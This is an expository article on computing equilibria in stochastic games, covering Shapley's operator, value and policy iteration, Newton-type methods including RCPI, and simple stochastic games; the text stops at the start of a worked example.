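# Computing equilibria in stochastic games

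## What is a stochastic game, and what is a solution?

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several players who act repeatedly in a situation that changes in response to their actions. At each step the game is in one of a finite number of states. The players choose actions, each receives a reward, and the game moves to a next state drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and everyone's actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and machine learning researchers often call it a Markov game. A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of planning under uncertainty, and one with a single state that lasts for one step is a normal-form game, the payoff table of elementary game theory.

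Computer scientists use stochastic games to check and design systems that react to their surroundings. In this use, one player represents the decisions a designer controls and the other represents those the designer does not (Chatterjee and Henzinger, *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*). Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, treat the model as the foundation of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Both uses require computing good play, and how hard that is depends heavily on whether the players' interests conflict, whether they take turns, and what they may remember. The computation is well understood for a single agent, so the definitions start with that case.

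### One agent

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from s to s′ after that action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies the reward rₜ at step t by γᵗ. The agent wants a strategy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

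Searching directly over strategies is awkward because each action affects both the immediate reward and the states the agent will face later. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which the agent reaches a good final state by choosing either action 1 twice or action 2 twice. "Always 1" and "always 2" are both optimal, but a strategy that tosses a fair coin in every state ends in a bad state half the time. The total reward involves products of the probabilities chosen in different states, so the usual tools for maximising concave functions do not apply.

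The way round this is to look for the values of the states first and the strategy afterwards. Let v(s) be the best expected total the agent can obtain from state s. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ], with the sum running over the next states s′.

The right-hand side defines a map from one list of estimates v to another. If two lists differ by at most d in every state, their images differ by at most γd, because averaging over next states cannot increase the difference and discounting multiplies it by γ. The map is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, a list that it leaves unchanged. This list is the true value of the MDP. An agent achieves it from every starting state by taking a maximising action in each state, which requires no randomness or memory. Strategies that use randomness or memory cannot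 do better, because under any strategy the expected reward from one step plus the discounted value of the next state, γv(s′), is at most v(s). Repeating this argument over more steps bounds the total expected reward by v(s), since the discounted value of the final state tends to zero.

Three methods for finding the fixed point are standard.

Value iteration starts from any list of estimates and applies the map repeatedly. The estimates converge to the true values because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Once a round changes no estimate by more than ε(1 − γ), every estimate is within ε of the true value and the user can stop.

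Policy iteration ("policy" is the usual word for a strategy in single-agent work) starts from a deterministic strategy, computes its exact value by solving a system of linear equations, switches in each state to an action that looks best given that value, and repeats. It works because a switch never lowers the value of any state, there are finitely many deterministic stationary strategies, and a strategy with no improving switch satisfies the Bellman equation.

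Linear programming minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Here the unknowns are the values v(s), and the program minimises their sum subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state and action. Applying the Bellman map to any list of values that meets these constraints can only lower the values towards the fixed point. The fixed point is therefore the smallest list that meets the constraints, so the program finds it.

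Every linear program has a companion program, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual's variables are the discounted amounts of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. The total reward is linear in these amounts but not in the strategy's probabilities. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2026) uses the same quantities to compute equilibria in models with very large numbers of players.

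### Several players

A stochastic game with n players has a finite set of states, a finite action set for each player, and a discount factor. A joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists one action per player. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) and each player's reward function rᵢ(s, a) depend on the state and the joint action. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. In a general-sum game, the rewards are unrestricted.

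A small example illustrates most of the definitions. The game has one continuing state and discount factor γ = 1/2. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the column player chooses Left or Right. The table gives the row player's reward and what happens next. After the game ends, all rewards are 0.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, continue | 0, end |
| Bottom | 0, end | 1, end |

We have not yet specified the column player's reward. The game is zero-sum if this reward is the negative of the row player's, and the players have common interests if the two rewards are equal.

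Suppose first that a single agent controls both actions, so the game is an MDP with four actions. The Bellman equation is v = max{1 + v/2, 1, 0, 0}. Top/Left attains the maximum, so v = 1 + v/2 and v = 2, which is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …. Value iteration from 0 produces 1, 1.5, 1.75, …, halving the error each round. Policy iteration starting from "always Bottom/Right" computes a value of 1 for that policy. Playing Top/Left once and then receiving that value would give 1.5, so policy iteration switches to Top/Left, which has value 2. In the linear program, the binding constraint is v ≥ 1 + v/2, which simplifies to v ≥ 2.

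With two separate players, each chooses only their own action. Suppose every player except player i has settled on a stationary strategy, a possibly randomised rule that depends only on the current state. Player i can then treat the others as part of the environment. Averaging over their random choices gives one expected reward and one distribution over next states for each state and each of player i's actions, so player i faces an MDP. Player i therefore has a best response that is stationary and deterministic, and any of the three methods will find one.

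In the example, suppose the column player chooses Left with probability 1/2 at every step. If the row player always chooses Top, the value satisfies v = ½(1 + v/2), which gives v = 2/3. Choosing Bottom yields 1/2, so Top is the best response.

We can check a proposed stationary solution by solving n separate MDPs, one for each player. Finding a solution is a different problem, because each player's MDP changes whenever another player changes strategy.

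### Who moves, which rewards count, and what a strategy may use

In a turn-based game, such as chess, a single player controls each state, and that player's action alone determines the rewards and the next state. In a simultaneous-move game, also called a concurrent game, several players choose at once in at least some states, as in the example. If the row player in the zero-sum version were predictable, the column player would answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left, and the row player would get nothing. Randomising protects against this, and Chatterjee and Henzinger point out that randomised strategies are more powerful than deterministic ones in simultaneous-move games. They also describe games in which a player tries to reach a target state and no strategy is optimal, though some come arbitrarily close.

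Rewards are commonly added up in three ways. A finite-horizon payoff is the total over a fixed number N of steps. A discounted payoff is the weighted infinite sum used above. An average payoff (mean payoff) is the long-run reward per step. If the running average does not converge, the usual convention is to take the lowest level to which it keeps returning. The choice of payoff can change the nature of a game. For the single agent in the example, Top/Left forever is worth N, 2 and 1 under the three criteria, while an immediate Bottom/Right is worth 1, 1 and 0. Rewards in any finite stretch of play, however large, do not affect the average, whereas discounting makes rewards in the distant future negligible.

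Some authors multiply discounted totals by 1 − γ, which keeps them on the same scale as a single reward. The one-agent value in the example is then 1 instead of 2. Daskalakis and colleagues use this convention. Under it, if rewards are between −1 and 1, the rewards after the first log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps contribute at most ε to the total.

Strategies differ in how much information they use:

- A stationary strategy depends only on the current state. It is a table with one probability for each state and action.
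- A time-dependent strategy, often called nonstationary Markov, also depends on the number of steps played so far. Written out in full it would be an infinite sequence of tables, but under discounting a finite number of tables followed by anything at all is nearly as good.
- A history-dependent strategy may use every past state and action. Players can then reward or punish earlier conduct, and the number of histories to plan for grows exponentially with the length of play.

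When two players have opposite interests, the simpler kinds of strategy suffice. According to *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (2019), time-dependent strategies are enough to attain the value of a finite-horizon game, and stationary strategies are enough under discounting. Time matters in a finite-horizon game because a player with one step left doesn't need to consider later states, and so may want to act differently from a player in the same state with a hundred steps left. In a discounted game that never ends, the future looks the same at every visit to a state.

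### What counts as a solution

The natural solution of a zero-sum stochastic game is its value. The value at a state s is the number v(s) such that, when play starts from s, one player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least v(s) and the other can hold it to at most v(s), either exactly or to within any positive error. Shapley proved that every finite discounted zero-sum stochastic game has a value.

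General-sum games need a different solution concept, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of independent strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) credits Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi with proving concurrently in 1964 that every finite discounted stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies. A player who considers deviating from such an equilibrium faces an MDP, and MDPs have stationary optimal strategies. We therefore only need to rule out stationary deviations, as *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) states explicitly.

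In the common-interest version of the example, playing Top/Left forever is a Nash equilibrium worth 2 to each player. Playing Bottom/Right forever is also a Nash equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone gets 0, but it is worth only 1 to each player. The game therefore has no single value, and someone who computes an equilibrium may well find the worse one.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a joint distribution over strategies from which no player gains by committing in advance to a different strategy. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the players need not randomise independently. One can picture a mediator who draws a joint action in each state and tells each player their part. In the common-interest example, let the mediator toss a fair coin at each step and announce Top/Left on heads and Bottom/Right on tails. Each player's value satisfies v = ½(1 + v/2) + ½, so v = 4/3. A row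 player who opts out before the toss faces a partner who goes Left half the time, and the best response to that, as computed above, is worth only 2/3. Neither player gains by opting out, so this is a CCE. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because no pair of independent randomisations produces it. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, so CCE is the weaker condition. In normal-form games a CCE is also much easier to compute, since linear programming finds one efficiently, while no efficient general method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium.

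Algorithms often aim for an ε-approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Suppose both players in the common-interest game choose actions by independent fair coin tosses at every step. Each then gets 4/7, and the best deviation yields 2/3, a gain of 2/21, so their behaviour is a 0.1-approximate Nash equilibrium. If payoffs are multiplied by 1 − γ, the gain halves to 1/21, so a value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the payoffs.

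An equilibrium can be defined in a stricter or a looser way, and the difference matters for the hardness results. In the stricter kind, which Daskalakis and colleagues call a perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state. The looser kind requires this only on average over the starting state, so it allows foolish play in states that the players never reach.

### What counts as fast

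Computer scientists measure running time against the size of the input, which here is the number of bits needed to write the game down. The input includes the states, the actions, and every reward and probability for each joint action, including the digits of each number. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, so thirty players with two actions each have more than a billion joint actions in every state. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the input size can therefore still be exponential in the number of players.

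An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. This is the usual theoretical standard for a tractable problem. In quasipolynomial time, the bound is 2 raised to a fixed power of log n, such as 2^((log₂ n)²). For n = 1024, these two example bounds are 2³⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰, while the exponential bound 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

NP ∩ coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which either answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether the value of a turn-based zero-sum game is at least 5 is such a problem. The proof is a good stationary strategy for one player or the other, because once that strategy is fixed, only an MDP remains to be solved. For decades nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, but Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists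 one among the breakthroughs he reported in late November 2026.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a normal-form game. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class. Researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem in PPAD, so a proof that a problem is PPAD-hard is strong evidence that it is intractable.

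Value iteration takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is a fixed constant such as 0.99, this is only a constant factor. If γ is part of the input, it can be exponentially close to 1, and the standard bound on the number of rounds is then exponential in the input size. For example, 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes about fifty bits to write, but the bound exceeds 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. Soleymani and Farina (2026) start from this difficulty in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. An algorithmic result is stronger if the algorithm stays fast when γ is part of the input, whereas a hardness result is stronger if it holds even for constant γ.

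The single-agent methods differ on this point. A polynomial-time algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) notes that value iteration runs in polynomial time for fixed γ, but it is not strongly polynomial because its number of operations also depends on the digits in the data. Yinyu Ye proved that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for fixed γ, but *An Analysis of Primal-Dual Algorithms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2016) reports that it can take exponential time when γ may vary with the input.

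Linear programming solves MDPs in polynomial time for any discount factor. Until 2026, every known polynomial bound for general linear programs depended on the number of digits in the input data. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Whether one existed was one of the two big open problems in optimization, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Because a discounted MDP can be written as a linear program with one variable per state and one constraint per state and action, the result also gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for MDPs, with γ as part of the input.

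## Why does dynamic programming work when two players are opposed?

The Bellman equation lets a single agent plan one step at a time, because one number per state summarizes everything that may happen later. With an opponent, neither player can just take a maximum, since the result also depends on what the other does. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, replaced the maximum with the value of a matrix game, and the rest of the single-agent argument carried over almost unchanged. His model was the first general dynamic model of a game, according to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015).

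### One step as a matrix game

Suppose that play is in state s of a two-player zero-sum game, and that both players know what each possible next state s′ is worth to the row player. Call that number v(s′). The only decision left is the current one, and it is an ordinary payoff table. If the row player chooses a and the column player chooses b, the row player gets

G(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′).

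The row player wants this number to be large, the column player wants it to be small, and both may randomise. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that every such table has a value, val(G). The row player can choose probabilities that guarantee an expected payoff of at least val(G), and the column player can choose probabilities that keep it to at most val(G).

A linear program finds the value. Its unknowns are a probability x(a) for each row a and the guaranteed payoff w. It maximises w subject to Σ x(a) G(a, b) ≥ w for every column b, with the probabilities non-negative and adding up to 1. One constraint per column is enough because a guarantee that holds against each column also holds against any mixture of them. The dual program gives the column player's optimal probabilities.

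For a two-by-two table with positive numbers c and d on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the constraints are cx ≥ w and d(1 − x) ≥ w, where x is the probability of the top row. The best x makes cx equal to d(1 − x), so x = d/(c + d) and w = cd/(c + d).

### Shapley's argument

Shapley's operator T takes a list of estimates v and returns, for each state, the value of the matrix game built from v. If the column player has only one action in every state, each matrix has a single column, the value of the game is the largest entry, and T is the Bellman map.

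The proof uses the fact that if no entry of a matrix game changes by more than d, the game's value changes by at most d. Suppose the row player keeps using the optimal probabilities for the old matrix. Each entry of the new matrix is at most d lower, so these probabilities still guarantee at least the old value minus d. The value therefore falls by at most d, and the same argument with the matrices swapped shows that it rises by at most d.

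Now take two lists of estimates that differ by at most d in every state. As with the Bellman map, averaging and discounting leave corresponding entries of the two tables at most γd apart. By the fact just proved, the values of the two games also differ by at most γd, so T is a contraction with factor γ.

It follows that T has exactly one fixed point. Each application of T multiplies the gap between successive lists by at most γ, so the lists converge from any starting list to some v\* with T(v\*) = v\*. Two fixed points a distance d apart would satisfy d ≤ γd, so d = 0 because γ < 1.

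It remains to show that v\*, the solution of the equation, also gives the value of the infinite game. Suppose that at every visit to a state s, the row player uses probabilities that are optimal in the table built from v\*. Then, whatever the column player does, the expected reward plus γ times the expected v\* of the next state is at least v\*(s). Applying this bound at each successive state shows that, after N steps from s, the expected discounted rewards so far plus γᴺ times the expected v\* of the state reached are at least v\*(s). The final term goes to zero as N grows, so the row player is guaranteed at least v\*(s). By the same argument, the column player can use optimal probabilities in the same tables to keep the row player's expected total at or below v\*(s).

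So v\*(s) is the value of the game from s, and both players have stationary optimal strategies. The guarantee holds even against an opponent who remembers the whole history, because the inequality at each step covers every choice the opponent might make there.

Shapley's model had a positive probability of stopping after every pair of actions, rather than a discount factor. The smallest of these stopping probabilities, σ, gave a contraction factor of 1 − σ. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) retrace the proof. Discounting by γ has the same effect on expected totals as ending the game with probability 1 − γ after each step. The stopping version is slightly more general because the probability of stopping may vary with the state and the actions.

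The proof uses the players' opposed interests in only one step, the claim that each matrix game has a single value, and that value changes by no more than the largest change in any entry.

### The example game and its irrational value

In the zero-sum version of the example game, only Top/Left continues, and the discount factor is 1/2. If the continuing state is worth v, the matrix game is:

| | Left | Right |
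|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 + v/2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

The formula for diagonal tables gives the fixed-point equation v = (1 + v/2)/(2 + v/2). Multiplying out gives v² + 3v − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is v = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.5616. In optimal play, the row player chooses Top with probability 1 − v ≈ 0.4384, and the column player chooses Left with the same probability. The row player chooses Top less than half the time, even though Top/Left is the most valuable cell, because if the row player favoured Top, the column player would respond by choosing Right.

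Value iteration from 0 produces 0.5, 0.5556 and 0.5610. The error falls about tenfold per round, although the contraction argument guarantees only a halving. Under optimal play, both players choose the continuing cell with probability 0.4384², or about 0.19, so an error in v changes the next estimate by only 0.19 × 1/2, or about a tenth, of its size. The guaranteed factor is 1/2 because the guarantee must also hold when both players always continue.

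The value of this game is irrational even though every number in its description is rational. *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (Vrieze, 1987) gives another example, a two-state game with discount factor 4/5 and value √5. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives a game whose value, on the scale of a single reward, is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), which is irrational unless 1 − γ is the square of a rational number.

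An MDP with rational data has a rational value because, as Renault explains, some deterministic stationary strategy is optimal, and its value solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients come directly from the data. The same reasoning covers turn-based games, in which neither player needs to randomise. With simultaneous moves, the optimal probabilities depend on the value v, and multiplying them by v makes the equations nonlinear.

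An algorithm that only adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares rational numbers can therefore never output the exact value of the example game. No single linear program can do it either, because a linear program with rational data has a rational optimum. Vrieze adapts the linear program for MDPs to games by adding the column player's probabilities as unknowns. The program minimises the sum of the values v(s), subject to the condition that no row action earns more than v(s) against those probabilities. In the example, with y the probability of Left, the constraints are y(1 + v/2) ≤ v and 1 − y ≤ v. Both hold with equality at the optimum, which gives v² + 3v − 2 = 0 again. The product of y and v makes the program nonlinear, and such programs often have local minima where a search can stop before finding the global minimum. Vrieze proved that every local minimum of this program is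 global, but the proof does not bound the time needed to reach one.

### How many rounds value iteration needs

Since exact answers are out of reach in general, the practical goal is to come within some ε of the value. Let R be the largest absolute reward. No value exceeds R/(1 − γ) in size, so value iteration started from 0 begins with an error of at most R/(1 − γ), and after k rounds the error is at most γᵏR/(1 − γ). This is below ε once

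k ≥ ln( R / (ε(1 − γ)) ) / ln(1/γ).

Because ln(1/γ) is at least 1 − γ, it is enough to take k = ln(R/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ), rounded up. For R = 1 and ε = 0.001, the exact formula gives 11 rounds when γ = 1/2, 1,146 when γ = 0.99, and about 13,800 when γ = 0.999. The number of rounds depends only logarithmically on the required accuracy and the size of the rewards.

The user can often stop earlier by using Vrieze's bounds, which depend on how much the estimates changed in the latest round. The true value of each state is at least its new estimate plus γ/(1 − γ) times the smallest change in any state, and at most its new estimate plus γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change. In the example, the third round raises the estimate for the continuing state by 0.0054 and leaves the estimate for the finished game unchanged, so the continuing state's value must lie between 0.5610 and 0.5664.

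A one-player example shows that no stopping rule removes the dependence on 1/(1 − γ). The player can either take a reward of 2⁴⁹ and stop, or move to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. If γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰, that state is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 2⁵⁰, so moving there is nearly twice as good as stopping. But after k rounds, value iteration has counted only k of the rewards, so its estimate for that state is at most k, and stopping looks better for at least the first 2⁴⁹ rounds, which take about 18 years at a million rounds per second. Adding one bit to both γ and the large reward doubles the number of rounds, so the number of rounds is exponential in the input size.

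Policy iteration avoids this trap because it finds the value of the rewarding state by solving v = 1 + γv. Researchers have therefore tried to extend it to games since the 1960s. Its evaluation step requires a fixed strategy, and a game has two players whose strategies could be fixed.

### Fixing one player or both

Hoffman and Karp (1966), in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, gave a convergent algorithm for games that never end. In its discounted form, each round begins with a list of estimates v and has two steps:

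1. In every state, the column player adopts probabilities that are optimal in the matrix game built from v.
2. The row player finds a best response to this strategy by solving an MDP, and the value of that MDP becomes the new v.

The method converges because its estimates approach the true value v\* from above. By responding optimally to a fixed column strategy, the row player gets at least v\*, so after the first round the estimates v are never below v\*. Suppose the column player uses the updated strategy for one step and v gives the payoff from then on. The row player's best response then yields T(v), which is at most v because the best response to the old strategy yielded v. Using the new strategy for more steps cannot raise this payoff. The next list therefore lies between v\* and T(v), so the round reduces the error at least as much as a round of value iteration would.

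In the example game, the method moves from 0 to 0.6667, 0.5714, 0.5625 and 0.5616. After the first round, these are the same numbers that value iteration would produce from 0.6667, because the row player's best response is then Bottom, which ends the game at once. Solving the MDP therefore involves only one step, and the extra work of doing so in every round gains nothing here.

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method in 1969 that takes less computation. Both players adopt strategies that are optimal in the current matrix games, and the new estimates are the values of playing those strategies forever. Since neither player has any decisions left to make, these values can be found by solving one system of linear equations. In the example, starting from an estimate of 0, each player tosses a fair coin, which gives 4/7 ≈ 0.5714. The next round gives 260/463 ≈ 0.561555, with an error of about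 two millionths. Value iteration needs six rounds to match that accuracy.

Newton's method is typically this fast. It solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent, solving the resulting linear equation, and repeating. Here the equation is T(v) − v = 0. If the players' current strategies are the only optimal ones, then near the current estimates T behaves like a linear map in which both players keep those strategies. Solving the resulting linear equation is the same as evaluating that pair of strategies.

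Newton's method can overshoot, however. Consider this game with γ = 3/4:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, continue | 0, continue |
| Bottom | 1, continue | 2, end |

The game's value is 2. The row player chooses Bottom, and the column player chooses Right, which gives the row player 2 and ends the game, because choosing Left forever would give the row player 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4.

If the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method starts by estimating the future to be worth 0, Bottom is better for the row player and Left is better for the column player. Playing that pair for ever is worth 4, so the estimate becomes 4. With the future worth 4, the column player would answer Bottom with Right, for a payoff of 2, while Top guarantees 3 by keeping the game going, so the row player switches to Top. But playing Top for ever yields 0, so the estimate returns to 0. The method alternates between 0 and 4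 without ever reaching the game's value, 2. Value iteration reaches 2 in three rounds (1, 1.75, 2), and Hoffman–Karp goes to 4 and then to 2 if the column player picks Right from among the optimal choices.

In an MDP, Newton's method is policy iteration, and it cannot cycle. The Bellman map of an MDP is a maximum of linear functions, so its graph bends only upwards, and after the first step Newton's estimates increase towards the solution from below. An opponent adds a minimum, which bends the graph downwards in places. In the cycling game, T(v) is the larger of 3v/4 and min(1 + 3v/4, 2). The tangent at 0 meets the line T(v) = v at 4, and the tangent at 4 meets it at 0, so Newton's method started at either point alternates between them.

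Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak knew of conditions that rule this out. Vrieze reports that the method always converges if γ is below 1/3, or if the players' actions have little enough influence on the next state. In 1973 Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair claimed to prove convergence for all discounted games, but van der Wal found a counterexample, so the proof can't be repaired. Value iteration is guaranteed to converge, but *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) reports that van der Wal found it slower in practice than this method.

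### A failed repair and its replacement

In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski addressed this problem with an algorithm that computes the same Newton step but may take only part of it. The algorithm measures progress by squaring the residual, T(v) − v, in each state and adding up the results. If the full step doesn't reduce this total enough, the algorithm repeatedly shrinks the step by a fixed factor until it does. In the cycling game above, half the Newton step from 0 lands exactly on 2.

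Their proof of convergence assumed that the total is a smooth function of v. Pérolat and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that it is generally not smooth, but suspected that the algorithm worked anyway. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, found a game with three states and γ = 0.6 on which the algorithm fails. Two of the states repeat forever, one paying the row player −1/2 per step and the other 1/2. In the third state, the column player chooses which of these two comes next, and the reward is −√2/2 either way.

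If the algorithm starts with estimates of 0, the two destinations look equally good, so the column player may pick either. Suppose the column player picks the wrong one, the state that gives the row player 1/2. The algorithm then computes the Newton step as if the column player will stick with this choice. But a step of any length α > 0 makes the other destination look better, and the column player switches. The sum of squared residuals then rises by about 0.121α + 1.129α², so the algorithm keeps shortening the step and never accepts one.

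Only one player has a real choice in this game, so it is an MDP, and the unrepaired method solves it in two rounds. The failure depends on starting exactly at a tie and breaking it the wrong way. Badger and colleagues think that in a modified game the algorithm might gradually approach a tie from elsewhere without ever crossing it, but they do not construct such a game. They do show that, in a variant of the game with γ = 0.8, the algorithm also fails from the starting point prescribed by the 1991 theorem, where every estimate equals the largest reward.

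The replacement is Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI). It measures the residual by its largest entry over the states instead of the sum of squares, because T is certain to shrink the largest entry. In each round, RCPI computes the full Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak proposal and checks its residual. If the residual is at most γ times the old one, RCPI accepts the proposal. If a limited number of value-iteration steps, m, would bring the residual down that far, RCPI applies them before accepting the proposal. Otherwise it discards the proposal and performs one ordinary round of value iteration from the old estimates.

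Either way, the residual falls by at least a factor γ per round, apart from a small allowance for solving the matrix games inexactly, so the algorithm cannot cycle. In the cycling game with m = 0, RCPI rejects the proposal of 4 twice, moving to 1 and then 1.75 by value iteration instead, and then accepts a proposal of 2, which is correct. The residual also provides a stopping test. If its largest entry is ψ, the players' strategies in the current matrix games form an ε-approximate equilibrium with ε = 2γψ/(1 − γ).

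Badger and colleagues timed the methods on randomly generated games. Their small games had 20 to 100 states and discount factors up to 0.99, and their large ones had 200 to 1,000 states and discount factors up to 0.999. The table gives median times in seconds. Hoffman–Karp was too slow for the large set.

| Method | Extra work per round, after the matrix games | Always converges | Small games | Large games |
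|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | none | yes | 3.4 | 253.0 |
| Hoffman–Karp | solve an MDP | yes | 0.5 | – |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | solve a linear system | no | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Filar–Tolwinski | solve a linear system, search for a step length | no | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| RCPI | solve a linear system, check the residual | yes | 0.3 | 2.3 |

RCPI is no faster than the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method, which it corrects, but it cannot get stuck. Median times do not show this advantage because they do not show whether some runs never finish. A second set of tests used robust MDPs, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities within set limits. The Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method fell into a cycle on inventory-management problems of this kind, although its median time was about the same as RCPI's.

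On the large problem sets, value iteration is the only other convergent method with reported times. RCPI was about 110 times faster than value iteration on games, about 280 times faster on inventory problems, about 6 times faster on a grid-navigation task and twice as fast on a gambling problem. On the small games, it was faster than Hoffman–Karp by less than a factor of two. The paper's abstract claims a larger advantage over other convergent algorithms, of "several orders of magnitude". Badger and colleagues generated the test games at random, drawing each player's number of actions in each state from 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. Random games seldom contain the delicate ties and long delays that make an algorithm slow, so the times show typical behaviour. In the worst case, the bound on RCPI's number of rounds is the same as for value iteration.

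## How fast are the classical algorithms when players take turns?

When players take turns, neither needs to randomise, because each matrix game in Shapley's operator has a single row or a single column. That leaves finitely many strategies, and researchers spent decades looking for a fast way to search them. In 2026 they found a quasipolynomial algorithm and then, by Kalai's account, a polynomial-time one, which settled the main theoretical question. The older methods are simpler, and their strengths and weaknesses are well understood.

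### Simple stochastic games

The standard test case is Anne Condon's simple stochastic game (SSG). Two players, Max and Min, move a token around a finite graph. Max chooses the next state from some states, Min chooses from others, and the rest are chance states, where the next state is random. Max wins if the token ever reaches a target state. The value of a state is the highest probability of winning that Max can guarantee from there. In *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices*, Gimbert and Horn (2009) give the example of a hardware component modelled as an SSG, with an error state as the target. Min is the driver software, Max is a user who may enter anything, and the chance states are the environment. An optimal strategy for Min is a driver that makes the error as unlikely as possible.

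SSGs have no discount factor, so the contraction argument needs a substitute for it. Condon's proof used stopping games, in which play reaches the target or a losing state with probability 1 whatever the players do. Over enough steps, the chance of having stopped has the same effect as discounting, and both players have optimal strategies that are stationary and deterministic. Adding a small chance of losing to every move turns any SSG into a stopping game. If that chance is small enough, strategies that are optimal in the new game are also optimal in the original.

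Without the stopping condition, the one-step equations can have false solutions. Suppose Max can move from state x to state y or take a 0.4 chance of winning, and Min can move from y back to x or give Max a 0.6 chance of winning. The equations hold whenever x and y have the same value between 0.4 and 0.6. The true value is 0.4, because Min can move back to x every time Max moves to y, so the token never reaches the target unless Max takes the 0.4 chance. Auger, Badin de Montjoye and Strozecki (2021), in *A Generic Strategy Improvement Method for Simple Stochastic Games*, therefore add a condition: a state may have value 0 only if Min can keep the token away from the target forever.

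Condon showed that deciding whether a state's value exceeds 1/2 is in NP ∩ coNP, so the problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. The problem is even in UP ∩ coUP, where each answer has exactly one acceptable proof, according to *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators* (Chatterjee, Luo et al., 2026). In a stopping game, that proof can be the list of values, since only one list satisfies the equations.

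### Four games that reduce to one

SSGs matter beyond their own applications because several other games reduce to them. In a parity game, each state has a whole number called its priority, and Max wins if the highest priority that recurs for ever is even. Researchers use parity games to check programs against logical specifications. *Unique End of Potential Line* (2018) lists a chain of polynomial-time reductions from parity games to mean-payoff games, discounted games and finally SSGs. The standard constructions are short:

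1. To turn a parity game with n states into a mean-payoff game, give each state of priority p the reward (−n)ᵖ. On any cycle, the highest priority then outweighs all the others together, so the average is positive exactly when that priority is even.
2. To turn a mean-payoff game with whole-number rewards of size at most W into a discounted one, set γ = 1 − 1/(4n³W). The value of a mean-payoff game is the average reward on a cycle, so it is a fraction with denominator at most n. The discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, is close enough to identify that fraction.
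3. To turn a discounted game into an SSG, rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. After a move with reward r, play continues with probability γ, reaches the target with probability (1 − γ)r, and otherwise ends in a loss. The probability of reaching the target equals the discounted total times 1 − γ.

In 2009 Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen proved that the four kinds of game are equivalent when they all allow chance moves. An algorithm for any one of them can solve the others if it is called a polynomial number of times. Part of this is easy, since an SSG is already a mean-payoff game with chance moves in which the target gives a reward of 1 forever and all other states give 0.

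Less was known about games without chance moves. *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (October 2026) noted that nobody knew a polynomial-time reduction from mean-payoff games back to parity games. This is why the quasipolynomial algorithm found for parity games in 2017 did not settle the other three.

### Strategy iteration on a small graph

Strategy iteration improves one player's strategy while the other always gives a best response. Consider this SSG:

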